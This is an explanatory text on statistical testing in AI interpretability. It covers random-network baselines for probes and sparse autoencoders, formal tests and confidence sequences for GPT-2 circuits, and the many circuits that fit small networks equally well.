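Some nulls are useless for some methods. A linear probe can undo a rotation of the activations by rotating its own weights, so with the usual penalty on squared weights it scores the same on the rotated activations. Every null result then equals the observed one, so p = 1 whatever the network has learned. Rotation is a suitable null for testing a claim that one particular neuron represents sentiment.

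The standard permutation test uses shuffled labels to detect a probe that merely memorises its training data. It would not have revealed the problem with the film reviews, because the probes on random copies of BERT would also have passed.

Results from a series of checkpoints are best read as a curve showing when a finding appears during training. Successive checkpoints of one training run resemble each other, so treating twenty of them as independent draws in the p-value formula would give a misleading result.

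### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Similarly, a sparse autoencoder trained on a random network might still produce features that are easy to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original networks and on three kinds of random ones. The first kind replaced all the trained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance, and the second did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third used Pythia's published weights from before training.

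They also ran a control that used the trained network but replaced each word's embedding with new noise every time the word occurred, so that no word had a consistent vector.

Heap and colleagues scored a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in new examples activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. A random network therefore seems to need little more than consistent word vectors to yield features that pass this test.

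Random layers might preserve such features because multiplying a sparse combination of patterns by a matrix gives another sparse combination. Suppose an input is x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the patterns and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W·noise. The patterns are now the columns of WD, and the same entries of z are active. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with non-linear steps may even make data look sparser than it was. They left open whether this effect or the preservation of existing sparsity matters more in language models.

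Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In the trained networks, this spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low, because most features responded to only one word or a handful. They conclude that a high average interpretability score does not show that an autoencoder has found anything in a trained network beyond what it would find in a random one, though they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

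Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, defended the method with much the same point. One argued that single-word features inflate the scores because "activates on this word" is the easiest explanation for a language model to guess and check. Another bet that features from random networks would be of much lower quality. The measurements of spread support both commenters, so the problem is with the chosen statistic. A test that used the spread instead of the interpretability score would distinguish the two kinds of network, at least in the later layers.

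Earlier results also point that way. Heap and colleagues note that interpretability scores did separate trained from random single-layer networks in a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues. In Heap's own data, the random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Chess may be a fairer test than text, because a useful concept such as a knight fork does not correspond to any single input symbol.

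### Partly random autoencoders on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder and kept the language model unchanged. Their null hypothesis is that an autoencoder can score well without having learned the features attributed to it.

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder decides which features are active on a given input, and the decoder holds a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activations. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

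- a frozen decoder, with random directions that never change;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 would mean no movement);
- a frozen encoder, with random weights that fix in advance what each feature responds to, apart from a threshold.

They trained all of these on Google's Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B. In the headline results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as a person's profession. Causal editing measures whether swapping features can change one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in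 Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

No single baseline achieved all of those numbers. The table gives averages over three training runs for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
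| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse at probing. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per measure across layers, models and types of autoencoder. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Each comparison had only three runs on each side, so the remaining ones are weak evidence that the two versions are equal.

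The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when features activate, and the encoder could still learn this in the first two baselines. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter null for those scores. It did worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. The frozen decoder in the table also had some information about the network, because its directions were drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations.

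The soft-frozen decoder still has considerable room to learn, because a direction with cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, where the corresponding figure is only 0.31, the causal editing score fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. These losses are modest for a decoder that can barely change, so the researchers' main criticism of the scores still holds.

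Autoencoders can evidently reconstruct data well without finding the features it was built from. In a test on artificial data built from 3,200 known features with realistically uneven frequencies, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor, so a Monte Carlo test with B = 20 would take ten days of computing for each baseline. With three runs, the formula cannot give a p-value below 1/4. This may be why researchers who study autoencoders compare a few runs instead of doing the test.

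The scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) scored one fixed autoencoder five times with different random seeds, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Single-feature probing scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so a gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in single runs could be noise. The threshold for interpretability was 0.016, so a gap between 0.87 and 0.90 looks real, though small. Chanin also found that most of the standard scores could not reliably rank similar autoencoders, so a near-tie between a trained autoencoder and a partly random one may reflect the limits of the score rather than a real similarity. The most reliable option Chanin found was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

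### Tests that trained autoencoders pass

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of autoencoders in general. Several other studies have found tasks on which training clearly helps.

One comparison uses the GPT-2 circuit that supplies a recipient's name. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues tried to control this behaviour by editing a few features at a time. An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse at this than trained ones. The result matters because researchers already understood the behaviour in some detail and so knew which pieces of information a good set of features should separate.

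*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses features to match terms in areas such as formal mathematics, knowledge graphs and different languages. It compares a trained autoencoder with a random encoder that has the same number of features (131,072) and the same sparsity. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other, on C# code. On formal mathematics it led by 0.10 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means that the right match always comes first. The random encoder did worse than the network's plain activations on every task in the comparison. The researchers set the criteria for success in advance, so it is less likely that the result depends on a lucky choice of statistic.

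Another approach is to retrain with different random seeds and see which features recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Two independent sets of random directions would almost never match so closely, so the recurrence must come from the activations rather than the starting values.

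Many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group recurred in almost none, a split hidden by the average over the whole autoencoder. Removing recurring features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many non-recurring ones. The non-recurring features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the recurring ones. Checking whether each feature recurs could therefore help a researcher decide which ones to take seriously.

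*Steering LLMs?* (2026) shows that autoencoders steer a model's output much better than earlier work had reported if researchers use labelled datasets to label the features. It compares autoencoders with simple alternatives such as prompting, which still worked better, but not with random ones, so its results do not bear on this question.

### What a low p-value leaves open

Passing a test against random networks does not show that a network uses the information a probe finds. Probes identify parts of speech more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from those of 100 random copies. BERT may compute whether a word is a noun because this helps it fill in missing words, which is its training task. It may instead have learned which words can replace one another, with parts of speech as a by-product that the probe can detect but no later layer uses. The trained network should outperform the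 random copies in either case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2021 study in which Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can find properties that a network inherits from its embeddings and never uses. Only an intervention, such as removing the information about parts of speech from BERT's activations, could distinguish these explanations.

Intervention experiments also need random circuits or random networks as null models, because a flexible enough alignment map can match an algorithm even to a random network.

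A low p-value also doesn't rule out a specific rival, as the two addition algorithms showed. If a larger study of film reviews found a significant advantage for trained BERT, one explanation would be that BERT combines words into an overall judgement. A rival would be that it has only learned better vectors for single words, so that "dreadful" lies close to "awful". Both explanations predict that trained BERT will beat its random copies. Their predictions differ for sentences such as "not bad at all", where the individual words are negative but the meaning is positive, so the probe is best tested on those sentences.

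## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 compared with other circuits

Different circuits may reproduce a network's behaviour equally well. Researchers have tested this most often on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, because John is giving the drink.

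A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

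### The 26 heads and a smaller rival

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed this to 26 heads in seven groups, three of which do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one, and pass on its position.
- S-inhibition heads act at the end of the sentence, where they use this information to steer later heads away from "John" (the S stands for "subject").
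- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads together provide another way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues discovered the last group, the backup name movers, when they ablated all the name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the name instead.

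*Interpretability in the Wild* measured faithfulness by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three different names. This average preserves the grammar and removes the information about which name is repeated. The logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

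A simpler circuit, with 13 of the 26 heads and no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so faithfulness was no reason to prefer the larger circuit. Wang and colleagues preferred it on a measure they called completeness, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model have the same effect on both. The smaller circuit failed when they removed heads at random or one group at a time, because other heads in the full model compensated for the missing ones. The 26-head circuit passed those checks. But when they searched for the removals that would most separate the circuit from the model, they found sets of heads that left the two up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly.

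If GPT-2 relies on repetition, as the proposed algorithm does, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses repetition, but it doesn't show that these 26 heads are the ones that detect it.

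### Five hypothesis tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned such checks into formal tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were synthetic, and their true structure was known because a compiler called Tracr had converted short programs into transformer weights. Earlier researchers had discovered the other four in trained models: the indirect-object circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year, both in GPT-2, and two circuits in very small transformers, one for repeating a sequence (induction) and one for naming the next argument in Python documentation (docstring).

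| Test and property | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: the circuit performs as well as the model | Each is about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt | Share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher | None; the true share should be between 40% and 60% |
| Independence: nothing relevant lies outside the circuit | With the circuit ablated, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the model's | A general measure of dependence between the two sets of scores | The same scores in shuffled order |
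| Minimality: every connection is needed | Removing a given connection matters more than removing an irrelevant one, over 90% of the time | How often it matters more | Connections on random paths added to the circuit |
| Sufficiency: the circuit is unusually faithful | It has less than a 90% chance of being more faithful than a random circuit | Share of random circuits it beats | 100 random circuits of a chosen size |
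| Partial necessity: ablating the circuit is unusually harmful | It has at most a 90% chance of doing more damage than ablating a random circuit | Share of random circuits whose ablation does less damage | 100 random circuits, drawn either from outside the circuit or from the whole model |

A low p-value counts against the candidate circuit in the tests of equivalence, independence and minimality, because their null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit. It counts in the candidate's favour in the tests of sufficiency and partial necessity, where the null hypothesis is that the candidate is unexceptional.

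The indirect-object circuit failed all three idealised tests. It scored higher than GPT-2 on only 24% of prompts, but this was the best result among the four discovered circuits, as the other three did so on between 3% and 10%. The equivalence test counts how often a circuit scores higher than GPT-2 and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored slightly too low on every prompt would therefore fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

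The independence test gave a p-value of 0.01. The scores of the network without the circuit were still somewhat related to those of the whole model, so the circuit did not include everything relevant to the task.

To test whether the indirect-object circuit was minimal, Shi and colleagues estimated how much the score changes when a connection that does nothing is removed. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections, and recorded the change in the score, repeating this 10,000 times. They considered an original connection unnecessary if removing it mattered no more than removing one of these random connections. Because they tested many connections, they applied the Bonferroni correction. They could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little loss of faithfulness. In the circuit that predicts later years, they could remove about half.

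Both synthetic circuits passed all three tests, as they should. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality. The docstring circuit passed minimality according to the paper's main text but failed it according to the appendix. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure in these tests, because a small sample can also keep a test from rejecting the null hypothesis. The induction data had only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

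### How much it means to beat a random circuit

The indirect-object circuit did much better against random circuits. To pass the sufficiency test at the 0.05 level, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of 100 random ones. The indirect-object circuit passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit can keep nearly all the connections and still lose an essential one. If a task needs 30 particular connections and a random circuit keeps each with probability 0.9, the chance that it keeps all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

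The circuit also passed both versions of the partial necessity test, but ablating it did more damage than ablating the entire model. Shi and colleagues ablated by substituting activations from a prompt with different names, so ablating everything gives the model's output on that other prompt. When only the circuit is ablated, the remaining heads still respond to the original names and may push the answer the wrong way. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. They concluded that damage from ablation alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

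Researchers have since made random circuits a common control. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) looked for circuits that help a model decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. In GPT-2 small and three newer models, it compared each circuit with random connections at the size where the circuit first reached 85% faithfulness. The circuits' faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points higher, so the random connections recovered almost none of the models' behaviour.

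A circuit can easily outperform a control that recovers nothing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 ranked above every random set. This comparison can rule out a worthless circuit, but it could not help anyone choose among those 75, which matters because repeated searches for a circuit often return different ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a more demanding control for ablation. It measures how much more accuracy a model loses when researchers ablate the circuit than when they ablate a control set matched for capacity, which separates damage to performance on the task from general damage to the model.

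### The published circuit under other measurements

Faithfulness also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Some studies ablated whole heads and others single connections. Some replaced activations with their averages and others with activations from a different prompt. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects these choices as well as the circuit.

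The indirect-object circuit's score depends on how the heads outside it are ablated. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how much of GPT-2's average logit difference the circuit recovers, with 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. It scored 0.956 when they replaced the other heads' activations with averages, but 0.644 when they used activations from a prompt with different names. Shi and colleagues also used different names, so part of the circuit's poor results in their tests may come from a harsher ablation than the one its discoverers chose.

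Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as GPT-2. Under average ablation, it gave the same name as GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those that GPT-2 got wrong. This low agreement on errors had little effect on earlier scores because GPT-2 made only 884 errors on 100,000 prompts. A rule that always gave the correct name would agree with GPT-2 99.1% of the time but reproduce none of its errors.

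The original circuit reproduced 14% of GPT-2's errors on new prompts. A search for a better circuit made 63 additions, each a head at a particular word position, and the extended circuit reproduced 75% of the errors. Its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, so most of the gain came from choosing the right heads and some from making the circuit bigger.

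The extension also revealed that the object John gives away affects which name GPT-2 chooses, although the original account's three-step algorithm leaves it out. In a prompt about giving someone a bone, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from "bone" with what they would have taken from "snack". Substitutions like this restored the right name on 107 of the 137 errors that the extension had newly reproduced.

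### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Comparisons between circuits also need error bars. Certified Interventional Fidelity, which Asiaee introduced in July 2026, is a set of statistical methods for attaching them to scores from intervention experiments. The researcher first writes the score as a mean:

θ = 𝔼[ Y(X, I) ], with X drawn from 𝒟 and I drawn from Π.

Here 𝒟 is a declared distribution of inputs, Π is a declared distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. In the GPT-2 experiments, X is a clean prompt paired with a corrupted one. The intervention I copies the clean activations of a chosen set of heads into the corrupted run. Y is the recovery, the share of the gap in logit difference between the two runs that the copied activations close, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

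With 2,000 prompts, the fixed-sample interval introduced earlier is the estimate plus or minus 3.0 percentage points. This is too narrow for someone who keeps checking the results, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, so the real error rate can rise well above 5%.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. A researcher can therefore stop collecting data at any point. One way to construct it is to divide the permitted error probability δ among the sample sizes, giving δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to the interval at size n. Using δₙ instead of δ in the ordinary formula widens the interval at 2,000 prompts from 3.0 to 7.0 points on either side.

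A second construction usually gives much narrower intervals. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each new score will be above or below a proposed mean m. After n scores, the gambler has

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)),

where λₜ is the size and direction of bet t, chosen before seeing the score. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval therefore consists of every m against which the gambler currently has less than 20 units. When the scores vary little, the gambler soon gets rich betting against a wrong mean, so the interval shrinks quickly. For the GPT-2 circuits, it extended only about 0.5 points on either side after 2,000 prompts.

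Asiaee tested these guarantees in 500 runs per setting. In one setting, the procedure checked the results after every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The lowest coverage in any setting was 93.0%, which the appendix shows was for the 90% intervals. Under the same conditions, the 95% intervals covered the true value in 96.6% of runs.

The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions she expects to fail, if she weights the results to correct for choosing them more often. In Asiaee's matched tests, however, ordinary random sampling required the least median effort, both to certify a good explanation and to rule out a poor one.

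### Three heads or thirteen

Asiaee applied the method to five circuits for the indirect-object task. The table gives the number of prompts the betting method needed to certify each circuit at two levels of recovery.

| Circuit | Prompts to certify at least 0.90 | Prompts to certify at least 0.95 | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 110 | 840 | 0.964 |
| 7 heads | 118 | 1,545 | 0.959 |
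| 9 heads | 104 | 413 | 0.970 |
| 11 heads | 104 | 369 | 0.971 |
| 13 heads | 102 | 357 | 0.972 |

With the wider intervals, certifying 0.90 took 1,875 prompts for the 13-head circuit and was not possible for the 3-head circuit within the budget of 2,000.

All five circuits pass both thresholds, so certification does not help to choose between them. After 2,000 prompts, the interval for the 3-head circuit is roughly 0.959 to 0.969, and the interval for the 13-head circuit is roughly 0.967 to 0.977. The slight overlap does not show that the two circuits are equally good.

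The right way to compare two circuits is to run both on the same prompts and calculate an interval for the average difference in their scores. Some prompts are harder than others for both circuits, so much of that variation cancels out in the difference. This reduces the number of prompts needed only if the method for calculating the interval takes advantage of the lower variation. With the simple fixed-sample formula, detecting a difference of 0.008 would take about 115,000 prompts, because the difference can range from −1 to 1. A betting interval could need far fewer. Asiaee describes such paired comparisons but does not report one for the GPT-2 circuits.

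Even a clear win for the 13-head circuit over the 3-head one would not show that the extra ten heads do what Wang and colleagues say they do. The 3-head circuit consists of name movers, which come last in the chain. Their activations on the clean prompt already contain the result of the earlier heads' work, so copying them into the corrupted run supplies the answer. Miller and colleagues also point out that restoring clean activations lets information flow through connections outside the circuit. Asiaee's scores show that a few heads carry the answer. Testing whether those heads could find it by themselves would require ablating everything else. On Wang and colleagues' account, the three name movers should then fail, because no other heads would be steering them away from the repeated name.

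### Mild and severe swaps

The choice of interventions can completely change the verdict on an explanation, as Asiaee found with a network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits. The explanations were simplified versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test took two images and swapped a random selection of the retained units between them, in both the original and the simplified network. The score was the share of tests in which the two networks then predicted the same digit.

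| How the 256 retained units were chosen or combined | Each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Each unit swapped with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Units whose activations vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Removed units merged into retained ones | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

Under mild swaps, all three versions were certified for agreement of at least 0.90, and the best needed only 64 tests. Under severe swaps, all three fell well short of 0.90. Reporting only the mild result would have meant certifying a simplification that fails about a third of the severe tests.

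The random version is as useful a comparison here as a random circuit. A network that keeps half its units at random passes the mild test, so passing is weak evidence that someone chose the units well. The severe test separates the versions more clearly, and a paired comparison helps. The merged version disagreed with the original network 3.3 percentage points less often than the random one. The simpler confidence sequence extended 6.7 points either side of that difference and could not exclude a tie, while the betting interval extended 1.6 points and excluded it.

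Severe swaps can create combinations of activations that never occur in ordinary use, but mild ones may leave most of the explanation untested, so neither swap probability is the correct one. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions.

### Searching through many circuits

A researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs to make a further correction, because the best score is partly due to luck. With the fixed-sample formula, the Bonferroni correction makes each interval about 20% wider for 5 candidates and less than twice as wide for 10,000. Running interventions on every candidate is usually a bigger burden than the wider intervals.

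He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured what happens without a correction. They paired prompts that differed only in which name was repeated, and copied the activations of a set of heads at the last word from one run into the other. A set was sufficient if the model switched to the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. They took the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the model's 144 heads alone and in every pair. The smallest sufficient set had three heads. In five models of the same design, trained from different random seeds, two were enough.

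With these exact results, they could check how often sampling leads to a false claim that some set of a given size reaches a threshold, when the best set actually falls half a percentage point short. A researcher who tried every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and trusted the highest score would make this mistake 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate would still be 16%.

He and colleagues propose a method that uses the same idea as the gambler. Evidence accumulates for each candidate that its success rate is above the threshold, and the researcher makes the claim once the average over all candidates reaches 20. If only one of 470 candidates is good, its evidence must reach roughly 9,400. Because evidence grows by multiplication, this takes only about three times as many interventions as reaching 20. The method produced no false claims of this kind in 3,600 trials on the GPT-2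 models.

The number of prompts needed to certify a claim depends mainly on how far the best candidate scores above the threshold, and halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. Asiaee's results show a similar pattern. Certifying a score above 0.95 took 357 prompts for the circuit that scored 0.972 and 1,545 for the one that scored 0.959.

Showing that no smaller circuit would be enough takes more computation, because every smaller circuit must be ruled out. In several newer language models, He and colleagues needed between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions to rule out all pairs of heads.

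## How many explanations fit the same network equally well

Several circuits in GPT-2 can pass the same test, but nobody can list every circuit in a model that large. A computer can list them all in a network with only a few neurons. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports the resulting counts for networks trained to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

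### Every candidate in a small network

The first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computes XOR without error. The researchers searched it for explanations in two different orders.

In the circuit-first order, they ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept the circuits that made no errors. They then looked for a logic gate that each neuron in those circuits might compute. To do this, they chose a cut-off for the neuron's activation, read values on one side as 1 and on the other as 0, and checked which gates would produce those values from the neurons that feed into it.

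In the algorithm-first approach, they wrote XOR as a formula, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They accepted a mapping from steps to neurons only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with no errors. These had an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas, and both fitted, with 159 placements between them.

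The researchers then repeated the searches on many networks of this size, each trained on a single gate.

| Average per network | Trained on clean inputs | Trained on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with no errors | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Algorithms with perfect IIA | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Placements per algorithm | 2.84 | 3.05 |

The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

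The circuit-first search finds so many interpretations partly because it never intervenes. In one circuit, two of the interpretations use the same cut-offs at the same neurons and differ only in the final gate. In one, the gate negates its first input and ignores the second. In the other, it outputs 1 only if the first input is 0 and the second is 1. Their outputs differ only when both inputs are 0, which never happens in an ordinary run, so an intervention that set both to 0 could distinguish them.

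IIA does involve interventions, and it leaves far fewer candidates. For one network, the researchers tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a fixed depth, and four fitted. Two of these are the other two with 0 and 1 swapped at some steps. That leaves a short formula, (A or B) and not (A and B), and a longer one that computes XOR and then combines the result with "A or B" once more.

The extra step doesn't change the output on ordinary inputs, but it can when a neuron's value is swapped for its value from another run. Suppose A and B are both 0, and the neuron that supplies "A or B" to the last step receives its value from a run in which B is 1. The short formula then gives 1 and the long one gives 0. The published list includes placements of both formulas that use the same neuron for this purpose. One network cannot produce both outputs, so by the definition of IIA at least one of the two placements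 should have failed. Fewer algorithms may actually match than the table shows.

### Size and training

The counts rise steeply with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

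Training one network to compute several gates reduced the number of explanations that fitted, up to about four gates. This is probably because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare parts that could carry the same computation. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted but not the number of placements for each. The researchers also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, so training is not the cause of the problem.

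The one larger network tested distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers are small enough to search, and they contain 3,209 circuits that reproduce the output. Joining any of these to all of the earlier layers gives a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits.

### Different circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can repeat this enumeration on a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that differs from the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the indirect-object task by penalising any connection that an earlier circuit had used. They found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that always gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one when all other connections were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections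 in either circuit. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy still falls to 46%, roughly what guessing would give. The two circuits are therefore not independent pathways like those in the two-node OR network, where removing one left the other working. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the many leftover connections interfere. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, so it would have passed over a fully independent pathway.

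Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Those 11 connections alone were enough to select the right name more than 90% of the time, as one would expect of a common core, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence that the circuits don't have one.

They reduced it further, to three connections that were still right 86.7% of the time. These lead from the input through the first MLP layer, which processes each word separately, to one late attention head and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it attends to all the earlier words equally. It would then lower the score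 of a name that occurs twice more than that of a name that occurs once, and in this task the repeated name is always wrong. That would explain the circuit's accuracy, but in the full network the same head attends to particular names, so a circuit can apparently do well by a shortcut that the full network does not use.

A stricter target makes the circuits more alike. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to favour the right name with circuits that had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% under the loose target and 34% under the strict one. The result still depended on trivial choices, such as the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer. When they changed that order, only 174 of the 608 connections selected in any run appeared in every run.

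### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers can search smaller groups of neurons completely. The interpretability company Goodfire showed in 2026 that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how much of such a group is necessary, using three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

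The questions take two steps to answer. To say who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King, for example, a model must first identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and patched in their activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the right one in 28 of 32 cases. Patching random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect.

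Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preference.

The effects of single neurons roughly add up, which may explain this result more simply than several mechanisms would. If a model prefers Scar by three and a half points and each of ten neurons takes away one point, any four of them will change the answer, so the group contains many different sets of four that do so. This explanation fits the finding that separate subsets were more common where the model's initial preference was weak (13 of 15 cases) than where it was strong (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

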